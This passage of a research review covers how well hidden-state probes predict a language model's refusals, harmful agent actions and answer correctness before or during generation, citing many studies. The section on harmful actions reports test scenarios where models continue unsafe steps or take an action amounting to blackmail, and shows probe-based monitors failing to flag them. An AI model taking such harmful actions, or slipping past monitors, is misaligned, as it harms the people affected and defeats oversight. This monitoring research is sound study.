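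The appendix also describes a numerical error worth checking for in other work. In an earlier version of the study, average pooling did little better than chance because the probe ran in 16-bit arithmetic. The classifier subtracts one score in the thousands from another to get a difference of about 1, but the 16-bit format rounds such scores to the nearest 8 or 16. Running the same probe in 32-bit arithmetic produced the high scores in the table.

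### How much of the reasoning a probe needs

When every request in a test set is harmful, a probe cannot score well just by recognizing harm. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) built such a test set from three benchmarks in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking*. They used five open reasoning models, which had become more likely to answer harmful requests after further training on reasoning.

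For each request, they had the model write a chain of thought, cut it after every sentence, and made the model answer immediately at each cut. An automatic judge labeled each answer safe or unsafe. They also stored the last-layer hidden state at the end of each sentence, reduced it to 50 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression. They tested the probe on requests it hadn't trained on and treated safe answers as the positive class because they were usually the minority.

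The probe for the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model had an F1 of 69.1% on the StrongReject benchmark with the full chain of thought, capped at 500 tokens. Random guesses in proportion to the labels scored 27.0%. The best text classifier, which judged whether the chain of thought itself was harmful, scored 51.8%, and GPT-4.1-nano scored 52.1%. On a sample of 60 cases, human annotators averaged 0.57 without training examples and 0.52 with them.

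The probe's advantage over text classifiers was smaller in the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. By area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, a text classifier scored slightly higher than the probe on the Qwen-based model (53.2% to 52.7%) and clearly higher on the Llama-based one (61.1% to 54.2%).

Chan and colleagues tested how early the probe could predict the model's final answer by applying it to partial chains of thought. For the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model, the probe's F1 rose in a nearly straight line from about 50% with none of the reasoning to between 75% and 80% with all of it. The line was the same whether the model had 500 or 4,000 tokens to think. Chan and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning to make a reliable prediction.

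A probe read after the prompt, before any reasoning, reaches an F1 of 50%, compared with 27% for random guessing, so the model's state at that point partly predicts which harmful requests it will answer. This gain over guessing is a little under half of the gain at the end of the reasoning.

That share is probably an underestimate, because the probe used at the starting point had trained on later hidden states. Chan and colleagues also trained a separate probe for each combination of sentences read and sentences still to come, but these did worse than the general probe. When they had read five sentences or fewer, their F1 fell to between 35% and 40% for answers many sentences ahead. Each combination offers at most one example per request, and StrongReject has only 313 requests. The general probe learned from tens of thousands of examples, though these came from the same few hundred requests.

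The R1-distilled models' scores, by contrast, leveled off instead of climbing steadily to the end. This fits what Yamaguchi and colleagues found for the Llama-based model, whose decision to comply was often fixed within the first sentence or so of reasoning.

One of the two studies of reasoning models finds a strong prediction after 30 tokens, while the other finds one only after half of the chain. The studies differ in what they measure as well as in their metrics. Chrabąszcz and colleagues include harmless requests, which a probe can rank low from the prompt alone. Chan and colleagues leave them out, so their curve shows how the model's reaction to a harmful request becomes predictable. Their curve is more relevant to an operator who already screens out harmless traffic.

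### Harmful actions

A harder test is to predict an agent's harmful action, such as a tool call, before the agent takes it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports negative results for three methods on three models.

The researchers started Llama-3.1-8B's reply with an unsafe opening and read probes at the last token of that opening. The probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome.

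An AUROC of 0.801 is compatible with a lead of 5.1 points because the lead depends on how common each outcome is. Suppose the more common outcome occurs in 75% of cases and the probe's scores for the two outcomes form bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.80, the best threshold is right about 79% of the time, four points better than always guessing the more common outcome. If the outcomes were evenly split, the same probe would be right about 72% of the time, a lead of 22 points.

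The subject area can account for part of the 0.801 if the model behaves badly more often in some areas than in others. Fomin and colleagues tested this by training the probe on one area and predicting behavior in another. The probe brought no improvement in five of six pairings. An operator who trains a monitor on one kind of task therefore has little reason to expect it to work on another.

Their second test used a direction that separates a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. When used as an alarm, however, the direction flagged none of the 143 contexts recorded before the model's turn and none of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe sequence of steps. Separating two models is evidently a different task from predicting when one of them will act.

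The third test used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model can take an action that amounts to blackmail. Fomin and colleagues wrote two versions of the scenario with the same beginning and compared the model's hidden states on them. The states were indistinguishable up to the first word that differed, so no probe on the shared part could have predicted which version would follow. If the input that prompts a harmful action arrives late, as it often can when an agent reads files or messages during a task, the probe has to be read again afterward.

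## Correctness of factual and multiple-choice answers

Refusals usually begin differently from answers, but a wrong answer can begin the same way as a right one. Whether a model answers correctly depends partly on the question's difficulty, which the prompt may reveal, and partly on what the model then writes. On most factual questions, a probe on the prompt predicts correctness well above chance, and a probe on the answer does better. For one small model, the gain from probing the answer instead of the prompt ranged from 0.02 on one set of questions to 0.24 on another.

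Early work treated predicting correctness before and after answering as different abilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. It also had models write an answer and then estimate P(True), the probability that the answer was right. P(IK) rose when the prompt contained relevant source material or a hint. On unfamiliar tasks, P(IK) still partly separated the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, but its values no longer matched the model's success rate. P(True) estimates improved when the model first saw several of its own sampled answers. A probe on the last prompt token estimates something like P(IK), and a probe on the finished answer estimates something like P(True), without asking the model for an estimate.

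### The same answers, read twice

Alkiek and colleagues made the most direct comparison, reading both positions on the same answers with the same labels. Qwen 3.5 4B answered multiple-choice questions from MedQA (clinical questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and BBH (general reasoning problems, of which they used 16 kinds). It answered each question once directly and once after a long chain of thought. A logistic regression then predicted whether the answer was correct, using the hidden state at either the last prompt token or the last generated token. A separate text classifier made the same prediction from the wording of the question. The AUROCs for the model without fine-tuning were:

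| Task and mode | Question text only | Pre-generation probe | Answer probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, direct | 0.540 | 0.594 | 0.716 | 0.122 |
| MedQA, thinking | 0.539 | 0.572 | 0.812 | 0.240 |
| MedMCQA, direct | 0.573 | 0.611 | 0.680 | 0.069 |
| MedMCQA, thinking | 0.574 | 0.645 | 0.716 | 0.071 |
| BBH, direct | 0.714 | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.017 |
| BBH, thinking | 0.805 | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.024 |

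The MedQA gains are several times their standard error, so chance can't explain them. The true BBH gains could be zero, because the test set has 906 questions and the model got only about 150 of them wrong when answering directly. This makes the standard error of the gain about 0.02, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUROCs.

Calling these answers "direct" is misleading, because the prompt instructs the model to write a reasoning field before the final letter. The direct answers averaged 565 tokens on MedQA, 450 on MedMCQA and 325 on BBH, compared with 4,723, 3,868 and 2,614 with thinking on. The answer probe therefore reads a state that follows several hundred tokens of written reasoning, and the gain of 0.122 on MedQA is probably larger than it would be if the model wrote only the answer letter.

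### Why the gain depends on the task

The text classifier helps explain the differences between tasks. On BBH it reached 0.714 for direct answers without any access to the model, only 0.021 below the pre-generation probe. BBH mixes tasks of very different difficulty, such as tracking three, five or seven shuffled objects, so a classifier can probably do well by recognizing the harder kinds. On MedQA the classifier reached only 0.540. Alkiek and colleagues conclude that success on the medical questions depends on whether the model knows the particular fact, which can't be determined from the wording. The pre-generation probe beat the text classifier in all six rows, but only by 0.02 to 0.07. On BBH the probe mostly predicts how hard the question is, and on MedQA it predicts little at all.

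This explains why the early reading does well on BBH, but not why the late reading adds so little. Fine-tuning suggests that the late state held more information about correctness than the original probe extracted. Alkiek and colleagues trained a small set of added weights so that the hidden states at both positions would predict correctness, with both positions counted equally in training. The model's accuracy changed by at most 1.7 points. For direct BBH answers, the answer probe rose from 0.752 to 0.914, but the pre-generation probe rose only from 0.735 to 0.762, so the answer probe's advantage grew from 0.017 to 0.152. The original advantage on BBH was therefore small largely because a linear probe could extract little from the unmodified model's late state.

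On MedQA, fine-tuning raised the pre-generation probe for direct answers from 0.594 to 0.639 and the answer probe from 0.716 to 0.840. The gap between the two probes widened in five of the six rows. The exception was MedQA with thinking, where the answer probe scored 0.812 before fine-tuning and the gap narrowed from 0.240 to 0.208. No pre-generation probe gained more than 0.045. Since the training optimized both positions equally, the last prompt token can probably provide little more information about correctness on these questions.

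Other models follow the same pattern. The table shows AUROCs after fine-tuning, with the pre-generation probe's before the slash and the answer probe's after it. The Qwen rows cover direct answers only, and the other rows average the two modes.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.604 / 0.777 | 0.615 / 0.720 | 0.702 / 0.822 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.679 / 0.836 | 0.702 / 0.791 | 0.785 / 0.897 |
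| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.650 / 0.819 | 0.681 / 0.738 | 0.824 / 0.875 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.745 / 0.851 | 0.727 / 0.780 | 0.830 / 0.881 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.611 / 0.766 | 0.658 / 0.759 | 0.878 / 0.909 |
| Cogito 8B | 0.611 / 0.727 | 0.645 / 0.676 | 0.753 / 0.841 |

The answer probe outperforms the pre-generation probe in all 18 comparisons, and every model shows its largest gain on MedQA. The gain is smaller for the 27B model than for the 2B model on all three tasks, mainly because the larger model's prompt state predicts correctness better. Each cell comes from one training run, so small differences between cells mean little. Alkiek and colleagues fine-tuned the 4B model twice, once for each of their two systems, and its pre-generation AUROC for direct MedQA answers was 0.639 in one run and 0.679 in the other. They probed both positions at the same layer, which they chose from a sweep on MedQA. A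 separate layer search for each position might change some of the gains.

### Answers of a few words

Written reasoning gives an answer probe a lot of extra material. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison on questions that mostly need no reasoning. It tests three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters on three sets of open factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions), where the answer is often a single token, and on MMLU-Pro, which has harder multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o labeled each answer correct or incorrect. The detector is a small transformer that reads one layer's states either for all the question tokens or for the question and answer together, so both versions combine many tokens.

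Adding the answer raised AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.012 to 0.069, and the average rose from 0.81 to 0.85. These results use the best layer for each combination, which may slightly inflate the scores of both versions. Even so, the average gain of about 0.04 is much smaller than the gains on MedQA, and the starting AUROC is much higher.

On MMLU-Pro, where answers take several steps, they also trained a detector on complete answers from Qwen2.5-7B, then tested it on growing portions of each answer. AUROC rose steadily, by 0.049, as the portion grew from the first 5% to the whole answer. That is nearly the whole gap between the question-only detector (0.822) and the full one (0.871) on the same questions, so the first 5% of the answer, unlike the opening of a refusal, added almost no information about the outcome.

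With a weaker detector, reading the question can work better than reading the answer. Bhatnagar and colleagues tested HaloScope, an older method, on both, and AUROC was higher on the question in 6 of the 12 combinations. The exact count is uncertain because two of HaloScope's answer scores are identical to the second decimal for Qwen and Gemma, which looks like a copying error.

### When a better probe matters more than a later one

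*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* gives a stronger example. It inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trains them together with a linear probe, while the model's weights stay fixed. The vectors act somewhat like a learned instruction, and the model can use all its layers to produce a state that the probe can read easily.

Three sizes of Qwen3 answered questions from TriviaQA, MedQA and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. At the second-last answer token, the trained vectors raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.755 to 0.868 for the 32B model, and they reliably improved it in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. When the method read the last prompt token instead, it still beat the ordinary linear probe on the finished answer in eight combinations, according to a paired bootstrap test.

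This result compares two different kinds of probe, so it shows how much a better probe improves prediction, not how much reading the answer does. It still gives reason for caution about published gains from reading the answer, because a study that found an ordinary linear probe more accurate on the answer might have found the opposite if it had improved only the probe read before the answer.

Fine-tuning didn't have this effect in the tests by Alkiek and colleagues. Their fine-tuned pre-generation probe beat the answer probe on the unmodified model only on BBH, and only narrowly. Answer length may account for part of the contrast. In the PEP experiments, models were asked for just a letter on MedQA and a brief answer on TriviaQA, so the late probe had little extra text to use. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the models solved GSM8K step by step and the early probe still did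 better in at least two of the three comparisons there.

The method also loses some of the convenience of an early reading, because its vectors at the start of the input change every later hidden state and the system has to process the prompt a second time to get a score. Training took about 85 minutes of GPU time for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and about 27 hours for the 32B model on GSM8K.

In the same paper, each model's detector also scored TriviaQA answers written by other models. For most answering models, the best detector was the one built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, even when a smaller model had written the answer. An answer probe therefore partly checks whether a finished claim is true, whichever model wrote it, which a probe on the question can't do because there is no answer yet.

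### What the question predicts on unfamiliar topics

Prompt probes could score well simply by learning which topics are hard in the training data, so a test on different data is more informative. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues ran one with a very simple probe. They averaged the last prompt token's hidden states over the TriviaQA questions a model answered correctly (μ₁) and over those it got wrong (μ₀), and took the difference as a correctness direction:

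w = μ₁ − μ₀, score(h) = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the midpoint of the two averages. Training on about 2,560 questions worked as well as training on all 48,540. The paper compares the direction with a text classifier, a logistic regression on a separate model's embeddings of the question. All the probes and classifiers were trained on TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

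| Test questions | Correctness direction | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models. A high AUROC on familiar questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects what the model knows. On new factual topics, the direction usually did clearly better, so the hidden state contains information about the particular model's knowledge that the question's wording doesn't.

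The TriviaQA direction nearly failed on GSM8K because it transferred poorly. A classifier built from it was right about half the time on GSM8K for every model, while one trained on GSM8K questions was right 65% to 67% of the time. The models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that they mostly answered without working through the steps, so the result may not carry over to models that reason first. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* found similarly poor transfer between trivia, medicine and math. When trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, both of its methods had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.63.

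The correctness direction also predicts abstention. Some models replied "I don't know" although the prompt asked for a specific kind of answer, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. Questions that got this reply had the lowest scores, below those that the model tried to answer and got wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer to a high-scoring question, it was often a near miss, such as a birth year off by one. The direction therefore seems to measure something like confidence. Part of its AUROC comes from predicting which questions the model will decline, which is easier than predicting errors. Orgad and colleagues exclude refusals from their tests for this reason, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

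### Predicting whether the answers will vary

A correctness label mixes what the model does with what is true in the world. Kossen and colleagues used a label that depends only on the model. For each question they sampled ten answers at a temperature of 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, using a second model to check that each answer implied the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the groups:

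H = −Σ p_k · log p_k

Here p_k is the share of the ten answers in group k. H ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to log 10 (about 2.3), when all ten differ in meaning. Kossen and colleagues split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy sets and trained linear probes to tell them apart.

At the second-last token of the answer, AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. The small gap to the last prompt token is expected, because the label describes the question and is the same for every answer the model might give. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical set with many yes/no questions, which allow few different answers, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe was mostly recognizing the question type. They tested what the probe measures more directly by adding a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The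 model's average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although the probe had never been trained on prompts with passages.

In the same study, probes trained on plain correctness did about equally well at both positions. The answers were only about 15 characters long, so there was little text between the two readings. Later work with longer answers found larger gains from the later reading, most clearly in the comparison by Alkiek and colleagues.

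On unfamiliar datasets, the entropy probes predicted errors better than probes trained on correctness, by 0.02 to 0.11 in AUROC. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly did better than either, but took roughly ten times the computation. Sampling may be unnecessary when correctness labels from the same dataset are available. With such labels, the question-only detector by Bhatnagar and colleagues beat sampled semantic entropy, which requires no labels, in 11 of 12 combinations.

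### The token that states the answer

A probe read on the last token of an answer can miss much of what the hidden states contain. The table gives the AUROCs for correctness that Orgad and colleagues measured in 2024 at the last token and at the exact answer token in two instruction-tuned models. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to.

| Model and dataset | Last prompt token | Last generated token | Exact answer token |
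|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

For Mistral, probing the exact answer token gives a gain of 0.09 to 0.20, while the first two columns alone show no gain from generation, or even a loss, on the same answers. For both models, the gain is largest on math, where the prompt predicts least.

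*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) offers one reason why the last token does worse. From ten sampled answers to each question, it found 491 pairs in which one answer was right, the other was wrong, and both ended in the same four words. Within a pair, the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B at the last answer token were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.869 (1 means that two vectors point in the same direction). The shared ending had largely obscured the fact stated earlier. A probe might still tell the two answers apart, because a small difference in the right direction can be enough.

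A probe read at the exact answer token can also help choose among several answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and selected the one the probe rated most likely to be correct. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points over ordinary decoding for some kinds of TriviaQA question where Mistral showed no preference for the right answer. The method added almost nothing where the model was already mostly right.

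Consistent mistakes are harder to detect. Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to recognize how a model behaves on a question across the 30 samples. The probes identified questions that drew many different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but the range was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. An operator should therefore expect either kind of reading to catch guesses more reliably than consistent errors.

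Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tried to separate the signal that comes from the question from the signal that comes from the answer. Across 12 models, they blocked the flow of information from the key words of the question to all later tokens and checked whether the answer probe's prediction changed. The prediction flipped for some answers and hardly changed for others. When they deleted the question and ran only the answer through the model, the probe's scores for the second group again stayed nearly the same. Answers whose predictions depended on the question were more often correct and tended to concern well-known subjects, while the others more often concerned obscure ones.

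If this is right, reading the answer helps a probe most when the model lacks the knowledge, because the probe can then find signs of error in the claim itself. But the sorting rule could produce some of the pattern without two separate mechanisms. If an answer cut off from its question tends to look wrong to the probe, verdicts of "correct" will flip and verdicts of "wrong" will stay. The answers whose verdicts flip would then be the more accurate ones because of how they were sorted.

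In small open models, asking the model directly for P(True) works much less well than using a probe. P(True) had AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.73 in tests by Orgad and colleagues. On the two models for which Luo and colleagues compared methods, its AUROCs were 0.45 to 0.58, against 0.70 to 0.89 for their ordinary probe. A hidden state can evidently contain information about correctness that the model's direct answer doesn't reflect. The version of P(True) that Kossen and colleagues used did better than their probes on unfamiliar tasks, but its prompt included worked examples and ten sampled answers to the question.

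### How much the question gives away

A rough way to compare these studies is to divide the prompt probe's AUROC gain over chance (0.5) by the answer probe's gain. If the prompt probe has an AUROC of 0.75 and the answer probe has 0.85, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.35, or 71%.

| Kind of answer | Prompt | Answer | Share available from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open factual questions (Bhatnagar and colleagues, nine combinations) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 88% |
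| TriviaQA at the exact answer token (Orgad and colleagues, two models) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Winobias at the exact answer token (Orgad and colleagues, two models) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 73% |
| Math at the exact answer token (Orgad and colleagues, two models) | 0.72 | 0.94 | 51% |
| MedQA with several hundred tokens of reasoning (Alkiek and colleagues) | 0.59 | 0.72 | 44% |
| MedQA with several thousand tokens of reasoning (Alkiek and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 23% |

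For short factual answers, a probe can get roughly three quarters to nine tenths of its predictive power from the question. These shares would change with a better probe on either the question or the answer. They also include the effect of question difficulty, which a classifier that never sees the model can often predict about as well on familiar material. The answer adds a modest amount on average, but that includes nearly all the information that could distinguish a right attempt from a wrong one at the same question.

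## Correctness after long reasoning and in code

A probe on the prompt is worse at predicting whether the answer will be right when the model reasons for thousands of tokens first. On math problems, such a probe's advantage over guessing fell by half as one model reasoned longer. Prompt probes do better on programming tasks, but so do classifiers that read only the task description. Probing later in the chain of thought usually improves predictions little until the answer is almost complete, although many of the studies are small and several stopped the model after about 500 tokens.

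### Longer reasoning, weaker prediction

Lugoloobi and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B's low, medium and high reasoning settings to vary the amount of reasoning on the same math problems. They sampled five solutions to each problem and counted it as solved if the most frequent answer was right. They trained probes on the closing template tokens of the prompt to predict whether the model solved the problem, and compared them with a classifier that uses only word frequencies and one that uses only the question's length. The AUROCs are averages over three sets of math problems.

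| Reasoning setting | Problems solved | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Word frequencies | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

One of the three test sets, a 2025 competition, has only 30 problems. At the high setting, GPT-OSS-20B got about two wrong, and an AUROC based on two failures has a standard error of about 0.17. If the three sets count equally, this one adds an uncertainty of nearly 0.06 to the average.

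A larger test shows the same decline. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on 640 problems from an American competition for secondary school students and tested them on 2,975 others. Here the probes predicted the share of the five attempts that succeeded. The rank correlation between prediction and outcome (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.58 at the low setting, 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. Part of this fall may come from the measure, because a share of five attempts can take only six values and ties become more common as the model solves more problems on all five attempts.

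Probes on the same prompts also predicted how hard students had found each problem, with a correlation of 0.83 or 0.84 at every setting. But the difficulty for students became less and less related to which problems the model failed.

### Why the prediction gets worse

When a model fails less often, the probe has fewer failures to learn from. If the success rates in the table also held for the 6,000 training problems in MATH, the largest dataset, the probe had about 800 failures at the low setting, 520 at medium and 480 at high. The linear probe's AUROC falls by another 0.06 between medium and high, even though the number of failures hardly changes, but noise alone could produce a difference of that size. A few hundred failures can also be enough to train a useful probe. In the code study described below, a probe trained on about 210 failures had an AUROC of 0.88.

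Another possibility is that the hidden state still contains the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. The neural network's AUROC of 0.76 at the high setting supports this. But the network did worse than the linear probe at medium, and at high its correlation with the success rate on the student competition problems was only 0.11, compared with 0.40 for the linear probe. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information may become harder to access. Overfitting could also explain the network's weaker results, since it had only 640 training problems in that test.

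Between the low and high settings, AUROC fell by 0.14 for the linear probe and by 0.10 for the word-frequency classifier, which does not use the model's hidden states. This suggests that most of the decline has little to do with the probe. Longer reasoning probably fixes many failures on problems that look hard, leaving failures that are less related to anything visible in the question.

Some of those remaining failures may be undecided when the model starts to write. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured how common this is for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard math problems. They took chains of thought that ended in a wrong answer, cut them at many points, and sampled 8 or 16 new continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates p_t, the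 probability of success given the prompt and the text so far. They sorted the failures by the highest value that p_t still reached at or after each point:

| Type of failure | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 10% or less from the start |
| Lost on the way | above 10% at first, then 10% or less from some step on |
| Still recoverable | above 10% at or after every step tested |

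At both model sizes, the most common failures were on problems beyond the model's ability, and fewer than half of the wrong chains began with a realistic chance of success. For most failures, the prompt therefore nearly determines the outcome, and a good enough pre-generation probe could predict them. For the rest, the model's choices during reasoning mattered. When a chain lost its chance at a particular step, that step usually came late. These results come from small models on problems chosen to be hard, and the mix of failures may differ for a stronger model that solves 92% of its problems.

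*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) adds indirect evidence from GPT-OSS-20B itself. Its probes read the hidden state before the chain of thought and predict which answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is right. They did considerably worse on GPT-OSS-20B than on ordinary chat models on every dataset except one, which tests spotting anachronisms, where the AUROC exceeded 0.9. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction often flipped the chat models' final answers but almost never flipped GPT-OSS-20B's. The paper's hypothesis is that reasoning models compute most of the answer within the chain of thought.

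Even weak predictions can be useful for choosing between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five options (two smaller models and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B) and sent each problem to the option with the highest value of

predicted chance of success − λ · cost

where λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's high setting at about 70% lower cost. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K it mainly chose one cheap model that was already as accurate as the expensive ones, so that saving owes little to predicting the outcome of individual questions.

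### Code

Programming tasks give cleaner labels because solutions can be checked with unit tests. Lugoloobi and colleagues also ran their probes on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and counted a task as solved if at least one of five attempts passed.

The linear probes had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90 for two small coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, which solved 14% and 15% of the tasks. The AUROC was 0.81 for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which solved 30%. The word-frequency classifier's AUROCs were slightly lower on the coding models, at 0.86 and 0.84, and slightly higher on the distilled one, at 0.83. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.71, and the word-frequency classifier's was about 0.65. The test set had at most 341 tasks, and each coding model solved about 50 of them, so a difference of 0.05 in AUROC has a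 standard error of around 0.03.

The high scores for weak models probably come from the tasks. A model that solves one task in seven solves mostly the simplest ones, and their descriptions are likely to look different from those of hard ones. GPT-OSS-20B's results on code also help explain its falling scores on math. On code, extra reasoning barely changed how often the model succeeded, and it also barely changed how well the probe predicted success. The success rate was 77% at the low and medium reasoning settings and 79% at high, and the probe's AUROC was 0.71, 0.67 and 0.69 at the three settings.

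Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, studied one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on 444 tasks from the same benchmark. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40.1% of them. A logistic regression on the last prompt token's hidden state predicted whether the first attempt would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Di Cicco chose the layer by nested cross-validation.

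Longer task descriptions tend to go with harder tasks, so the probe might simply detect length. To test this, Di Cicco fitted a line for each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state that predicts it from the prompt's length n in tokens, and kept only the remainder:

h′_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j · n)

Here h_j is the j-th number in the hidden state, and a_j and b_j come from the training tasks only.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC | Reported 95% interval |
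|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 | ± 0.008 |
| Hidden state with the length effect removed | 0.842 | ± 0.010 |
| Prompt length alone | 0.657 | ± 0.014 |

The intervals are too narrow because they describe how much the average varies between random splits of the same 444 tasks. For a new set of 444 tasks, the usual formula gives an interval of about ±0.035.

The correction removes only the linear effect of length. It doesn't remove the effects of the task's topic, wording or difficulty, and Di Cicco didn't test a classifier that reads the description. Lugoloobi and colleagues reported word-frequency scores of 0.83 to 0.86 for their three smaller models. Those models differ from Di Cicco's and the label was more lenient, but the scores suggest that much of the 0.842 could come from recognizing easy tasks. Di Cicco also stopped each attempt at 1,024 tokens, so some failures may be solutions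 that were cut off before they finished.

When a model's program failed, Di Cicco showed the model its code and the error message and let it try again, up to four times. Of the 266 tasks that failed at first, only 20 ever passed, and the success rate on the first retry was 5.3%. If every task had had the same 40% chance of passing on each attempt, far more retries would have worked. Success in this test therefore seems to depend more on the task than on the attempt, so a probe read before generation could in principle predict it well. But a retry that includes the failed code isn't an independent attempt, and Di Cicco didn't rerun the tasks that passed.

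Neither code study includes a probe on the generated program, so they can't show how much reading the code would add.

### Reading correctness along the chain of thought

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested how well correctness can be predicted before the first token and as the model writes. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve math problems step by step with greedy decoding, then balanced the data so that half of the answers were right. Each dataset had 10,000 answers for training and 1,000 for testing. A small neural network predicted whether the answer would be right from the last prompt token, and again after each tenth of the model's text. BERT, an older language model used here as a text classifier, made the same prediction from the words alone. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50.

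| Model and dataset | Probe, 0% of text | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% | BERT, 0% | BERT, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AQuA (algebra) | 60.0 | 51.5 | 60.1 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama, Olympiad | 76.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 | 75.9 | 69.1 | 66.9 |
| Llama, school exams | 69.1 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
| Mistral, AQuA (algebra) | 64.7 | 54.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
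| Mistral, Olympiad | 71.8 | 71.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 68.8 | 69.6 |
| Mistral, school exams | 67.1 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 68.5 |

Averaged over the six rows, accuracy rose by 1.6 points over the first 90% of the text and by 4.1 points over the last 10%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so most of the small changes within a row are not meaningful. The largest jump was 12.8 points, for Mistral on AQuA. AQuA is multiple choice, and when Mistral got a wrong result, it often ended by remarking that none of the options seemed to fit, which BERT also detected.

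The comparison somewhat favors the early reading, because Afzal and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on the prompt and used it at every later point.

A limit of 512 generated tokens also affects these labels. Llama's Olympiad solutions averaged 402 tokens, so many probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that 60.6% of a small model's answers to 600 grade-school problems counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that stated a readable result were correct. Under a tight limit, a correctness probe may partly be predicting whether the solution will be short.

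David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, used the same 512-token limit and measured AUROC at fixed token counts, but not at zero. David tested the probe on a fifth of a dataset of 750 easy and 750 hard math problems. Its AUROC was 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning and stayed near 0.8 past 100 tokens.

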